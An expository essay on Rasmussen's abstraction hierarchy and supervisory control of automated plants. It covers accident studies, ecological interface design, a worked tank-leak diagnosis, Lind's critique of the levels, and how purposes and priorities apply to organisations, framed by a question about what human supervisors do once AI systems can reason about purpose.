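# Rasmussen's Abstraction Hierarchy and the Level of Purpose Left to Human Supervisors

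## Why control rooms needed a description of purpose

The abstraction hierarchy describes a technical system, such as a power station, at five levels, from its purpose down to the shape and material of its parts. Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018), a Danish engineer, developed it at the Risø National Laboratory in Roskilde and first set it out in a 1979 technical report. He had in mind control-room operators who supervise largely automated plants. His skill-rule-knowledge framework describes how such operators control a plant through practised patterns, stored rules, or reasoning with a model of the system.

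AI systems now reason about purposes and priorities as well as about equipment. Together, the two schemes seem to suggest that machines look after the equipment while people remain responsible for the purpose. That common belief was easier to hold when no machine could work with a purpose stated in words. If a machine can reason about what a plant, a firm or a research programme is for, what does its human supervisor do that the machine does not?

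### What a supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for, monitors and corrects a machine that does the direct control. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the name by comparing the computer to an office staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and then condense the detailed results into a summary the supervisor can use.

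Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop, and includes setting subgoals. Teaching means programming the plan into the computer (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct"). While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments to its settings. If something goes wrong, the supervisor intervenes to stop or bypass the automatic control. What the supervisor learns improves the next plan. In the simplest case, which hardly needs a computer, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, monitoring an automatic process and intervening in it.

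The supervisor in this account plans by setting subgoals under a task goal that somebody else has given, and does not choose the ultimate goal. The block diagrams in Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) show the objectives as an input from outside the system.

The operator is the person at the controls, or in Sheridan's wording a person who intentionally interacts with a machine to produce a result. The designer decides beforehand how the plant will work, and those decisions are built into the equipment and the operators' training. An automatic controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. A mental model is the representation that an operator presumably has of the plant, how it works and its present state. Sheridan calls it hypothetical, and nobody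 can inspect one directly.

The terms "language model" and "AI agent" are newer than this literature. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, so it can take in goals and reasons written in ordinary words. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it runs a program or sends a command, reads the result and picks the next step.

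In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported the belief of the time that people did far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances. One reason they gave was that engineers could not quantify the control criteria or write the system's equations for such circumstances. Criteria for a language model do not have to be written as equations, which weakens this reason for having a human supervisor but does not show that a machine applies the criteria well.

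### From instruments to operators

Rasmussen and Lind's *Coping with complexity* (1981) repeats engineers' usual description of a control room during a disturbance, with thousands of instruments, hundreds of alarms and a couple of screaming horns. It also cites an earlier description of the work as 99% boredom and 1% horror. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) similarly describes jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

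Research at Risø began with equipment and turned to operators later, a shift that Kant (2016) traces in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*. Denmark had set up the laboratory to study the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Rasmussen belonged to its electronics group, which worked on reactor instruments. The group's early reports, from 1962 and 1963, dealt with redundant instrument channels and failure data for electronic equipment. Reliability in this sense is the capacity of a piece of hardware to keep working as its designer intended. But a designer cannot think through every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment for each of them may cost too much. Operators are flexible and can deal with the faults that remain. Their flexibility can also cause problems, and in notes from 1976 Rasmussen and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system" because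 nobody could predict what an inventive person would do in the course of an error.

In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) read published accident reports to see where operators got into trouble. He reasoned that operators adapt so well to a poor display that its defects would show only in complex or stressful periods. He took 29 nuclear cases with major consequences for plant or staff, all reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material remotely.

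Most of these accidents began during non-routine work, such as first start-up, experiments or maintenance. Only about five arose in routine operation, and a technical failure set off each of those. Human error started roughly three quarters of the 29, but simple slips, such as accidentally moving a control, played an essential part in only three, presumably because designers had allowed for them. In the typical reactor accident, somebody left the plant in an unsafe state after a repair or calibration, and the operator at the console did not notice. Sometimes this was because the display lacked the data, and sometimes because the operator did not trust a reading that pointed to a rare and dangerous state.

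Reactors shut down automatically after many kinds of error, which might hide people's mistakes. Rasmussen therefore also looked at about a hundred air accidents, since an aircraft in flight has no such safeguard. Slips again played a small part, and technical failures mattered in only a minority of the accidents. Most of the failures occurred when a crew had to adjust its procedures while considering many parameters at once, typically when landing in bad weather using both instruments and sight.

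Rasmussen concluded that the operators' main difficulty in non-routine situations was identifying the conditions they were working in. In nearly all the nuclear cases, they could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the actual state of the plant.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, later summarized the same review in stronger terms, saying the errors arose because operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. The 1969 paper supports "unfamiliar" much better than "unanticipated". In about a third of the nuclear cases, an important feature of the accident was that somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure, and such a procedure exists because somebody foresaw the danger. Operators had "improved" it, as Rasmussen put it, because it was inefficient on normal days. He also warned that his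 reading was subjective and the cases too few for statistics. Accident reports also leave out the occasions when an operator noticed something odd and corrected it, so they cannot show how often improvisation works.

Rasmussen borrowed an example of failed identification from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky one small area at a time, found that a star had shifted between two observations. He crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and did not investigate further. The star was Neptune, which astronomers discovered half a century later. In Rasmussen's interpretation, Lalande's goal was to collect and record numbers, so the shifted point looked like a mistake in his notes. Someone whose goal was to study a physical system might have looked again. Similarly, an operator who sees a strange reading may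 want to explain it, keep production going or protect the plant and its staff, and these goals can lead to different next steps.

### Events that nobody listed

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are to operators and to designers. *Familiar* events happen often, and operators have learned to handle them through training and long practice. *Unfamiliar but anticipated* events, such as a break in a steam pipe, are rare, so operators have little experience with them, but designers have foreseen them and provided a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. *Unfamiliar and unanticipated* events are also rare, and operators have to improvise because designers did not foresee them and provided nothing.

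An unanticipated event becomes an anticipated one once somebody has written it up, even though its physics has not changed. After each accident, designers can therefore add the new fault to their list, work out which readings would reveal it, and write instructions. Much of the work on displays after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 went this way. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this procedure cannot, by definition, cope with events nobody has anticipated, because designers choose which events to plan for before they choose what information to display. The starting list is also never complete, since it contains only representative scenarios that designers have judged likely and severe enough to consider.

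Lists can fail even in events that designers foresaw. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, consider instructions that a designer has filed under headings such as "small" or "large" pipe breaks. Real breaks vary more than the headings do, and the equipment available to respond depends on maintenance schedules and repair errors. An operator who follows the instructions to the letter will therefore sometimes do the wrong thing. To judge whether a procedure still fits, he needs to know what the designer assumed when writing it. Rasmussen and Goodstein were just as doubtful about computers that offer advice from stored fault analyses, which risk "giving trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

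Automation does not remove the difficulty, because an automatic controller carries out responses its designer worked out in advance. The designer seldom trusts it completely, so tells the operators to watch it and step in if it fails. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet still expect that same person to take over in abnormal conditions.

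The alternative from Risø was to describe the plant in working order instead of listing its faults. Vicente and Rasmussen explain that because engineers build a system in a certain way for a certain purpose, certain relations hold between its variables while it works as intended. These relations are constraints, and they break when something fails. In a water tank, for example, the rate at which the volume changes must equal the inflow minus the outflow. If the meters show 10 litres a second going in and 8 coming out, the tank should gain 2 litres a second. If the level stays still instead, something is wrong, perhaps a leak or a bad meter. The operator can tell there is a problem without needing a list of possible faults.

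This works only if the display shows every variable in the relation. Without the outflow meter, the operator can't interpret a steady level. Since nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, the display has to cover every constraint that affects the plant's goals. Even then, as Vicente and Rasmussen admit, operators may overlook or misread the information.

Somebody has to know the goals to say which constraints bear on them. Rasmussen and Goodstein go further and hold that a state counts as a fault only in relation to the functions and purposes that people intended. Suppose the tank is losing 2 litres a second and the meters agree exactly with the falling level. All is well if the staff are emptying it for cleaning, but if it holds the reserve of cooling water, the plant may be in serious trouble. The readings are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot distinguish them from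 the readings alone.

The operator also needs to know the plant's purpose when he decides what to do. In a major disturbance, Rasmussen and Goodstein would have him first consider the consequences for safety and production, and whether to shut the plant down or put it on standby. He would generally look for the broken part last.

Operators rarely had the designer's reasons at hand. Manuals explained how the equipment behaved, but Rasmussen and Goodstein reported that the reasons for building it that way lay in company practice or a designer's personal preferences. When operating organisations asked a supplier about these reasons, they typically received the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew had moved to another position. An operator deciding during an emergency whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks certain actions for safety, has no time to ask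 the supplier.

Vicente and Rasmussen built on this argument to develop ecological interface design, a method of designing displays that show operators the plant's constraints, including those that come from its purpose. The displays are meant to support practised action, rule-following and reasoning, without forcing operators to reason harder than the task demands.

Someone or something in the control room has to know what the plant is for, but the argument so far does not show that it has to be a person. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves cite an artificial intelligence program, by a researcher named Davis, that diagnosed digital circuits without a list of known faults by comparing the values a working circuit should produce with the values it found. Control theorists had used a similar comparison in systems meant to detect, diagnose and compensate for faults automatically. Vicente and Rasmussen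 left all of those tasks to the operator, and their display was meant only to supply the information. Five years earlier, Rasmussen and Goodstein had divided the work differently. Their computer would check its measurements against mass and energy balances, locate the disturbance and report it without recommending anything, and the operators would decide which goal came first.

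## The five levels, from functional purpose to physical form

The abstraction hierarchy combines knowledge of a plant's purposes and its equipment in one description. An operator who sees a water level falling can use it to check what the water is for, judge whether the fall matters, and find out what the equipment allows them to do about it.

Rasmussen identified the levels partly by recording operators in process plants and technicians who talked aloud while they searched for faults in electronic equipment. He noticed that they described the same machine in several ways, often while making a single decision. A technician might mention a missing signal, then an amplifier, then a scorched resistor.

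Rasmussen and Lind argue that a plant has no fixed complexity, since even a simple object becomes complex under a microscope. A control room with one indicator for each sensor offers only one picture of the plant, which must be as detailed as any situation could require. With several levels, an operator can start with a coarse picture and ask for detail only where the trouble seems to be.

### What stands at each level

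A conventional power station, which burns fuel to make steam and drives a turbine with it, has all five levels.

*Functional purpose* is what the system is for and the limits it must stay within. The station has to deliver a certain amount of electricity to the grid without endangering its staff or exceeding its permitted emissions. Steam is not part of this purpose, and a wind farm could have nearly the same one.

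*Abstract function* covers the balances that must hold if the station is to meet its purpose. Rasmussen and Lind describe this level as the causal structure of the plant, in flows of mass, energy and information. They draw the station as a system that distributes the fuel's energy to the electric grid and the environment. If the fuel releases 1,000 megawatts and the grid takes 400, the other 600 must leave as heat through the cooling tower and the chimney, or heat builds up inside the plant. Instruments can measure some of these quantities directly, such as the flow of a liquid or its level in a tank. Energy flows have to be computed from other readings, so a display for this level needs calculation as well as a new layout.

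The *generalized function* level describes standard processes, such as heat transfer or storage, without specifying the equipment that carries them out. An engineer who understands heat transfer can reason about it in both a power station and a dairy.

*Physical function* is what particular components do and can do, in mechanical, electrical or chemical terms. For example, one of the station's feedwater pumps, which return water to the boiler, might pump at most 200 kilograms a second.

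*Physical form* describes the appearance, material and location of the components. The pump has a steel casing and stands behind the boiler, which anyone repairing it needs to know.

The boundaries between the levels are less firm than their names suggest. In *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks*, Ham and Yoon (2000) defined the levels for a nuclear plant's secondary cooling system. They listed steam generation, condensation and feedwater heating as physical functions because the operator can control them. Rasmussen and Lind count heat transfer as a generalized function, so condensation could equally well be placed one level higher. A later critique, *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, finds methodological and conceptual problems in the scheme.

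Vicente and Rasmussen say five levels have proved useful for process control, but they expect the number and content of the levels to vary with the constraints of each field. Lorin (2022), in *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, used all five to describe software he works on, which releases new versions of other programs in stages. Its purpose is to move each version from testing to live use in the order its owner has set. Its abstract functions include a repeated check on whether a version may advance. The generalized functions include a queue and a database, the physical functions are the particular products that do those jobs, and the physical form includes the source files and the regions where the copies run.

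Software has no mass to conserve, and Lorin's abstract functions are tasks more than balances that must hold. A constraint closer to Rasmussen's meaning would be that every version in live use has passed its checks. If a running version has no record of a passed check, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

### Why and how

A person looking at one process can find why the plant needs it at the level above, and how the plant does it at the level below. For example, the power station boils water to carry energy from the fuel to the turbine, and it does so with a boiler and feedwater pumps. If the operator then looks down a level at a pump, boiling water is the "why", and the pump's shaft, casing and position are the "how".

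According to Rasmussen and Lind, an operator needs only three neighbouring levels at any one time: the process, its purpose and its implementation. As his attention shifts, he asks about the same three things at each new level. Together these questions produce the designer's whole hierarchy, though he probably never notices that it has five levels.

They also list ways a process can serve the level above. It may carry out part of the higher function, as flowing water does when it transports heat, supply material or energy that the higher function uses up, or keep some condition within limits, such as the pressure in a vessel or the state of a pump's bearings. In their power station example, the steam system transports energy only while feedwater flows and the water levels are right. Without feedwater, the energy transport system does not exist, even though every pipe of the steam system is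 still in place.

The links between levels usually form what engineers call a many-to-many mapping. One purpose can be achieved by many means, and one piece of equipment can serve many purposes. In Lorin's example of a car, an electric motor and an internal combustion engine both turn stored energy into motion. A single pump in a plant might feed the boiler on most days and supply the fire hoses in an emergency.

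Nobody can work out what a plant is for from its equipment alone. A complete drawing of a pump, down to the alloy of the blades, does not show whether the pump feeds a boiler or drains a cellar. The purpose does not determine the choice of equipment either. Moving up a level therefore removes detail but also adds the principle by which the parts work together. Rasmussen and Lind point out that in a man-made system this principle comes from the purpose.

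The mapping is useful when something breaks. If a pump fails, the operator can go up a level to ask what it was doing, then come back down to find another way to do it, perhaps with a standby pump or a tank on higher ground. He has to look out for side effects, since the standby pump may already be serving some other purpose. Rasmussen and Lind explain that designers also have to go back up each time they choose a means, to check what else it will do, and that they often must add a control loop to suppress unwanted behaviour.

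### Reasons run downward, causes run upward

A feedwater pump runs because the boiler needs water, which is a reason from the level above, and because its motor is receiving current, which is a cause from the level below. If the pump stops because a bearing has seized, only a cause explains the stop, since the boiler still needs as much water and nobody designed the bearing to seize.

Rasmussen and Lind take this distinction from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Requirements for proper working come down the hierarchy from the purpose, while the equipment's capabilities and limits, and the effects of technical faults, come up from the bottom. An operator's task at any level begins with the gap between what the plant should be doing, judged from the levels above, and what it is actually doing, which depends on the levels below.

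The target makes the operator's diagnosis easier. Rasmussen and Lind (1982) observe in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* that the operator has to identify how the plant's state differs from a normal, specified or forbidden one, rather than identify it from nothing. This gives some structure even to events that nobody foresaw.

The rule about causes holds for broken equipment, but a system can also fail its purpose when nothing is broken. Suppose an operator means to set a water heater to 40 °C and types 30. Every component works as its maker intended, but the customer gets water that is too cold. The error is a wrong requirement passed down from a higher level of the hierarchy, so a technician who inspects the heater for damage will find none.

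### What kind of hierarchy this is

The word "hierarchy" usually suggests an army or a company, with superiors giving orders to subordinates. The abstraction hierarchy belongs to a different class, which the systems theorists Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara called stratified, and which they distinguished from others such as hierarchies of decision-making. Vicente and Rasmussen list five properties of a stratified hierarchy:

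1. Every level describes the same system. An operator who turns from the mass balance to the pumps has changed the description and is still looking at the same plant.
2. Each level has its own terms and principles. Conservation of energy belongs to one level of the power station, and the corrosion of steel to another.
3. The choice of levels depends on the observer, with his particular knowledge and his interest in controlling the system, although some levels may seem natural for a given system.
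4. The requirements at one level limit what counts as meaningful operation on the levels below, while the effects of the lower levels determine how the state of the system develops.
5. Crossing levels increases understanding. A move upward shows what something means for the goals, and a move downward shows in more detail how the system achieves them.

Besides these properties, the abstraction hierarchy has a means-ends relation, which ties each level to the goals of the system. Other hierarchies could have all of the same properties without this relation, and may order their levels by size, speed or authority.

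Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the benefit with the repair of a television. A technician starts from the set's general functions and finds that the power supply is faulty. He then moves down a level and examines only the components that contribute to the power supply. If the set had 400 components, divided evenly among 8 functions, he would need at most 8 checks to find the function and 50 more to find the part. Checking the components one by one could take 400 checks.

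Dividing the television by circuit board would also narrow the search, but less usefully. One board might hold parts of both the power supply and the sound system, while the rest of the power supply is on another board. The technician would then check components that have nothing to do with the failed function and miss some that do. A functional search rules out fewer components when one component serves several functions, because that component belongs on more than one list.

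People seem to search like this. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess masters, expert programmers, professional troubleshooters and nuclear plant operators, in which researchers could map what people said while solving a problem onto an abstraction hierarchy. In nearly all of these studies, people began with general functions and worked towards details. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who already has five categories can often fit a remark into one of them. Many other studies report that experts organize their knowledge in a "functional hierarchy", but they rarely define the term, and Vicente and Rasmussen do not claim those results as support for their own scheme.

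### Abstraction and size

Rasmussen and Lind distinguish moving up the abstraction hierarchy from looking at a larger part of the plant, though the two are easy to confuse. Levels of abstraction differ in the kind of concept a person uses to describe the plant. Part-whole decomposition concerns how much of the plant the person is looking at, and divides it into subsystems, then equipment, then components, and finally nuts and bolts.

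A description's level of abstraction does not depend on how much of the system it covers. An aerial photograph of a power station shows the physical form of the whole plant, while a statement that a certain valve exists to protect the boiler from excess pressure gives the purpose of one small component. Analysts therefore often draw a grid with abstraction down one side and decomposition across the top, so that they can describe a part of any size at any level.

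In practice, abstraction and level of detail tend to change together. People talk about the purpose of whole plants and the material of single parts, and less often about the material of a whole plant. The essay *function abstraction and meaning implications for sensemaking* (2017) describes how Rasmussen saw the same pattern in fault-finding, where people's reasoning tended to move along the diagonal of the grid, from the primary function of a whole device towards the arrangement of its small parts.

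Rasmussen and Lind find the diagonal in design as well. An idealized designer starts from the overall purpose, then selects a flow of production, the physical processes, the equipment and lastly the components. Operators starting up a plant work in the opposite direction, at least in size. They bring several small units into steady operation separately, connect them into a larger unit and stabilize it before going further. Rasmussen and Lind compare this to Herbert Simon's story of a watchmaker who builds his watches from stable subassemblies, so that when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

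### Why every relevant constraint has to be visible

Each level of the hierarchy contains its own class of constraints. Emission limits belong to the functional purpose, conservation of mass to the abstract function, and a pump's maximum flow to the physical function. Vicente and Rasmussen require a display to show every constraint that bears on the plant's goals, so it has to draw on all the levels. If it omits one of these constraints, the operator will see no sign on the screen of a fault that breaks only that constraint. Designers can leave out constraints that don't bear on the goals, which keeps the display to a manageable size.

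*Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) uses detailed examples to support the claim that such a description is sufficient for reasoning about unanticipated faults. Rasmussen and Lind note that measurements can supply only part of what the computer needs to display it, and that the designer must provide much of the rest, including the purpose of each operating mode and the target state at each level. Lorin reports the same difficulty with software, where ready-made monitoring tools have no information about the purpose of the particular system they monitor. Each organization would therefore have to build the top levels into its own displays, and in 2022 he had not yet seen an operator's interface in his field that did this well.

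The operator still has to decide at which level to state the problem. Rasmussen and Lind advise him to identify the disturbance in terms of mass and energy flows if he wants to keep production going. To remove its cause, he has to identify the physical part. They admit that this is circular, because the right level depends on his goal, and his goal depends on the state of the plant, which he is still trying to identify. They conclude that he needs a reasonable order of search and a way to set priorities.

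### A leak in a heated tank

The following example plant uses invented numbers. A tank receives 5 kilograms of water a second at 20 °C and must deliver 5 kilograms a second at 40 °C. Heating one kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.18 kilojoules, so the heater must supply 5 × 4.18 × 20 = 418 kilowatts. The tank holds 900 kilograms of water, 1.5 metres deep. One automatic controller keeps the tank at 40 °C, and another adjusts the delivery valve so that 5 kilograms a second reach the customer.

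| Level | The heated tank |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver 5 kg/s of water at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in stored mass; heat supplied minus heat carried away equals the change in stored heat |
| Generalized function | Supplying, heating, storing and transporting water |
| Physical function | What the inlet pipe, heater, tank, outlet pump, outlet pipe and delivery valve each do and can do |
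| Physical form | The material, shape and position of each of these |

The outlet pipe cracks between the pump and the delivery valve, and 0.5 kilograms of water escape each second. The controller opens the valve a little further to keep the delivery at 5 kilograms a second, so the pump now draws 5.5 from the tank. The tank still receives only 5, so it loses 0.5 kilograms a second.

At the level of functional purpose, nothing has changed, because the customer still receives the right amount of water at the right temperature. The leak doesn't affect the heater's power either, which stays at 418 kilowatts because the heater still warms 5 kilograms of incoming water a second and the water that escapes is already warm.

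The instruments first show a problem at the level of abstract function. The inlet and delivery meters both read 5 kilograms a second, so the stored mass should be constant, but the reading on the tank gauge is falling by 5 centimetres a minute. The mass balance does not close, which may mean that water is escaping or that one of the three instruments is wrong.

The energy balance helps to decide between these. If the inlet meter were reading too high and only 4.5 kilograms a second were coming in, the heater would need 4.5 × 4.18 × 20 = 376 kilowatts. It is drawing 418, so the full 5 kilograms must be reaching the tank. This means that the inlet meter is not reading too high and the pipe between it and the tank is not leaking. A second gauge confirms that the level really is falling, and the customer's meter also shows 5 kilograms a second arriving, so water is escaping somewhere after it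 has entered the tank.

The operator can now go down to generalized function and ask which process is failing. The supply and the heating are working normally. A meter at the outlet pump reads 5.5 kilograms a second, half a kilogram more than the tank receives. This accounts for the whole loss from the store, so the tank is not leaking. The transport of water to the customer takes in 5.5 kilograms a second but delivers only 5, so the fault is in that process.

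At the level of physical function, the pump, the valve and the outlet pipe transport the water. The pump is producing the pressure it should at 5.5 kilograms a second, and the valve is passing the flow it should for its opening, so the fault is in the outlet pipe, which is failing to contain the water.

The last step is at the level of physical form. Somebody walks along the pipe and finds wet insulation at a bend behind the tank, with a cracked weld underneath. The repair crew needs to know where the crack is and what the pipe is made of, and neither appears in the mass balance. The search has also narrowed from the whole plant to a single weld, so its path on the grid is diagonal.

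Measurement error limits this method. If each flow meter may be wrong by 1 per cent, or 0.05 kilograms a second, the balance may be wrong by up to 0.1. A loss of 0.5 stands out clearly. A leak of 0.05 would still slowly empty the tank, but the operator could not tell from these meters whether water was escaping or the true inflow was slightly smaller than the true delivery.

The fault developed in the opposite order to the search. The weld cracked, the pipe stopped containing its water, some of the water was lost in transport, and the mass balance failed, all within moments. The system could still serve its purpose for much longer because the tank had 900 kilograms in reserve. At a loss of 0.5 kilograms a second, the reserve lasts 30 minutes. After that, at most 4.5 kilograms a second can reach the customer. In a real tank, problems would start earlier because the heater has to stay under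 water. An operator who notices the falling level in the first minute has time to find the crack, and can meanwhile keep the level steady by raising the inflow to 5.5 kilograms a second, if the heater can supply 460 kilowatts.

Rasmussen and Lind want the computer to look for abnormalities from the bottom up, because the effects of a fault appear first at the low levels. Once the computer has given an early warning, the operator should begin his search at the top. A cleaner who saw the puddle behind the tank might know about the leak before anyone in the control room, without knowing whether it mattered. A supervisor who watched only the delivered flow and its temperature would know what mattered, but wouldn't learn of the leak until the tank was empty.

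## Where purposes and priorities are hard to state

The heated tank is an easy case because its purpose can be stated in one line and engineers can quantify its balances. In larger plants, analysts disagree about what belongs on which level. In a hospital or a firm, they may also disagree about its purpose.

### Lind's criticism

Morten Lind helped set out the levels in Rasmussen and Lind's 1981 report, but later criticised them. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he analyses examples from power plants and concludes that the levels and the links between them have only a vague meaning. He also wants analysts to stop committing to a fixed number of levels.

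Published hierarchies support his complaint about the levels. In *Work Domain Analysis*, a guide to building such hierarchies, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) reviewed many of them and found that analysts fill the same level with different things. At the level of physical function, some describe what the equipment can do, while others only list its name. The name may not be enough, because a pump that circulates fluid in a nuclear power plant during production can heat the fluid during start-up, and the entry "pump" does not distinguish the two functions.

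The upward links are supposed to answer "why," but "why" can cover different relations. A feedwater pump's purpose is to supply the boiler with water. The level above the boiler's heat transfer contains the energy balance, but nobody built the boiler to conserve energy. Energy is conserved whether or not the boiler works, so the balance is a limit on what the boiler can do rather than its purpose. Naikar and colleagues notice a related ambiguity at the same place in the hierarchy, where the upward link can also describe how well a function has to perform.

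A water-circulation pump shows why a fixed number of levels can be a problem. In an example from the Technical University of Denmark, the pump converts energy as a means of circulating water, and in a power station the circulating water is in turn a means of carrying energy to the turbine. This chain runs from energy to water and back to energy, but the five-level scheme has only one level for energy flows, above processes such as circulation. If the analyst adds the oil that protects the pump's bearings, and the smaller pump that moves the oil, the chain has more links than the scheme has levels. Lind wants analysts to focus more on how they identify the levels of a particular plant.

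### How far the reply answers him

Defenders can cite Vicente and Rasmussen's point that the levels vary with the domain, which makes the hierarchy a family of representations. Vicente kept this view in a 1999 textbook, but Rasmussen moved away from it. According to Naikar and colleagues, he once thought the five levels might be an artifact of thermodynamic systems, but by 2000 he was convinced they were conceptually necessary and sufficient. Most published hierarchies have five levels, and a few have three or four.

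In his reply, Vicente accepts Lind's point about the number of levels but doesn't explain how an analyst can find the right ones. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose a procedure. The analyst collects examples of what people do, asks "how" and "why" about each, groups the answers into categories, and arranges the categories as means and ends. For example, someone boiling pasta at home says she uses a pot and a stove, and chose pasta because she got home late. Her answers give three levels: objects, the function of cooking, and time as a priority. Beginners often put "boiling pasta" on a level below "cooking", which adds detail but not a new kind of concept.

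The procedure makes the analyst's choices easier to follow, but it does not give the levels a fixed meaning. Naikar and colleagues suggest that safety usually belongs among the purposes, and a measure such as the number of injuries on the level below, but that the analyst should put safety at the fourth level if workers reason about it there. Two analysts who interviewed different workers could therefore produce different hierarchies, with no way to decide between them. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, say that the levels depend on human conventions, not on laws of nature. That is a fair description, but a convention can still be exact enough for two people to get the same answer, as they do when they measure the same table in metres.

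The vagueness may do little harm to an operator. The search for the cracked pipe would have succeeded whichever level contained "transporting water", because the mass balance revealed the loss. The vagueness does more harm when somebody wants to compare two hierarchies or program a computer to reason with one. The reply therefore answers Lind's point about the number of levels but leaves his complaint about their meaning largely unanswered.

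### Multilevel flow modelling

Lind's own method, multilevel flow modelling, has a stricter vocabulary. Lind (2011), in *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling*, treats an industrial plant as a system that provides the means to serve purposes in its environment. The modeller describes the plant with a small set of flow functions, each of which applies to mass or energy:

- A *source* supplies it and a *sink* receives it.
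- A *transport* moves it from one place to another, and a *barrier* prevents it from moving.
- A *storage* accumulates it.
- A *balance* joins or divides flows without accumulating anything.

Goals are separate items in the model. One kind of link shows which group of functions achieves a goal, and another shows which function depends on that goal being met. These dependencies determine the number of levels, so the modeller does not have to choose it beforehand.

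In the heated tank, the water supply is a source of mass, the inlet pipe a transport, the tank a storage, the outlet pipe another transport, and the customer a sink. The heater is a source of energy. The modeller also writes down a goal for the water, "keep the heater covered", and marks the transfer of heat as depending on it. If more water leaves the tank than enters it, a program with this model can infer that the level will fall, that the goal will eventually fail, and that the heating will fail as a result. It can also work backwards from a falling level to the possible causes, which are too little inflow, too much outflow or a leak from the tank.

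In *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control*, Lind models a nuclear power plant in this way and explains that engineers can derive its control requirements from the model. He concedes in his 2003 critique that any attempt to clarify the meaning of the abstraction hierarchy will reduce the range of domains it can describe. Sources, sinks and barriers suit water and heat but have no obvious counterpart for a patient's dignity or a promise to the staff. A purpose such as "keep the heater covered" is also much easier to test than "treat patients fairly".

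### Physical law and human intention

In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) distinguishes causal systems, intentional systems and formal games. A causal system, such as a pump, behaves regularly because of physical law. An intentional system, such as a company, behaves regularly because the people in it want certain things and accept certain limits. In a formal game, such as a cryptogram, the regularity comes from fixed rules that need no wider context.

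The distinction affects how people predict what a system will do. An engineer predicts a pump's behaviour from its parts, reasoning up the hierarchy. A manager who wants to predict a competitor reasons down it, from what the competitor values, has just learned and can do. For the manager, gossip may be the best available evidence of what people have begun to want. Rasmussen and colleagues use the distinction to explain the management researcher Henry Mintzberg's finding that top executives preferred meetings, and even gossip, to statistics and status reports.

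A company is a physical system, like a pump, but nobody could predict its next decision from physics quickly enough for the prediction to be useful. Rasmussen and colleagues group complex computer programs with social systems for the same reason. One of their examples is the expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge. In practice, a user predicts what such a program will do from its purpose, without tracing its circuits.

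Rasmussen and colleagues also cite an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird that suggests how much knowing a rule's purpose can help. People saw four cards and had to choose which to turn over to test a rule. In one version, any card with a vowel on one side was supposed to have an odd number on the other, so the right choices were the vowel and the even number. About 13 per cent of answers were correct. In the other version, the cards were bills, and a supervisor had to sign the back of any bill over $50, so the right choices were the large bill and the unsigned bill. Although the problems have the same form, about 70 per cent of answers to this one were correct. Rasmussen and colleagues think that people solved it by considering why a supervisor signs bills. Familiarity with bills may also have helped.

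Most workplaces mix causal and intentional regularity. Naikar and colleagues describe a range that Rasmussen set out in later work, with industrial process plants at the causal end. In these plants, the automatic controls and operating procedures embody the designers' intentions, and the staff's personal preferences matter little. Hospitals and offices are in the middle, where managers set policy but staff still make many choices. Public websites are at the intentional end. Their visitors all have different aims, so an analyst can describe the sites' purposes only in very general terms.

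Where a place falls on this range also depends on why somebody is describing it. If the purpose of a house is to provide shelter, the analyst deals mainly with walls, heat and rain, but if its purpose is the family's wellbeing, the analyst has to include what the family wants.

### When balances become priorities

At the level of abstract function, money and people are often an organisation's counterparts to mass and energy. Rasmussen and colleagues observe that these are conserved too, though only by human convention: "you do not kill people or burn money". An accountant who finds that $10,000 has left one account without reaching another reasons much like the operator with the leaking tank.

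But balanced accounts do not show whether a firm should spend its money on wages or machines, so the level must also include priorities. Rasmussen later renamed the level "values and priority measures", and Naikar and colleagues adopted the new label because it suits organisations as well as process plants. They define its contents as criteria people use to judge progress towards the purposes and to decide which functions should receive resources.

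In one example, a household wants its income to exceed its expenses by $500 a week. It normally allows $100 for groceries and $80 for recreation. If it is only just meeting the criterion and a $60 medical bill arrives, it has to cut its combined spending on groceries and recreation from $180 to $120. The wording of the criterion also matters. If the household has to save at least $500, it may spend anything above that on pleasure, but it may not do so if it has to minimise its expenses.

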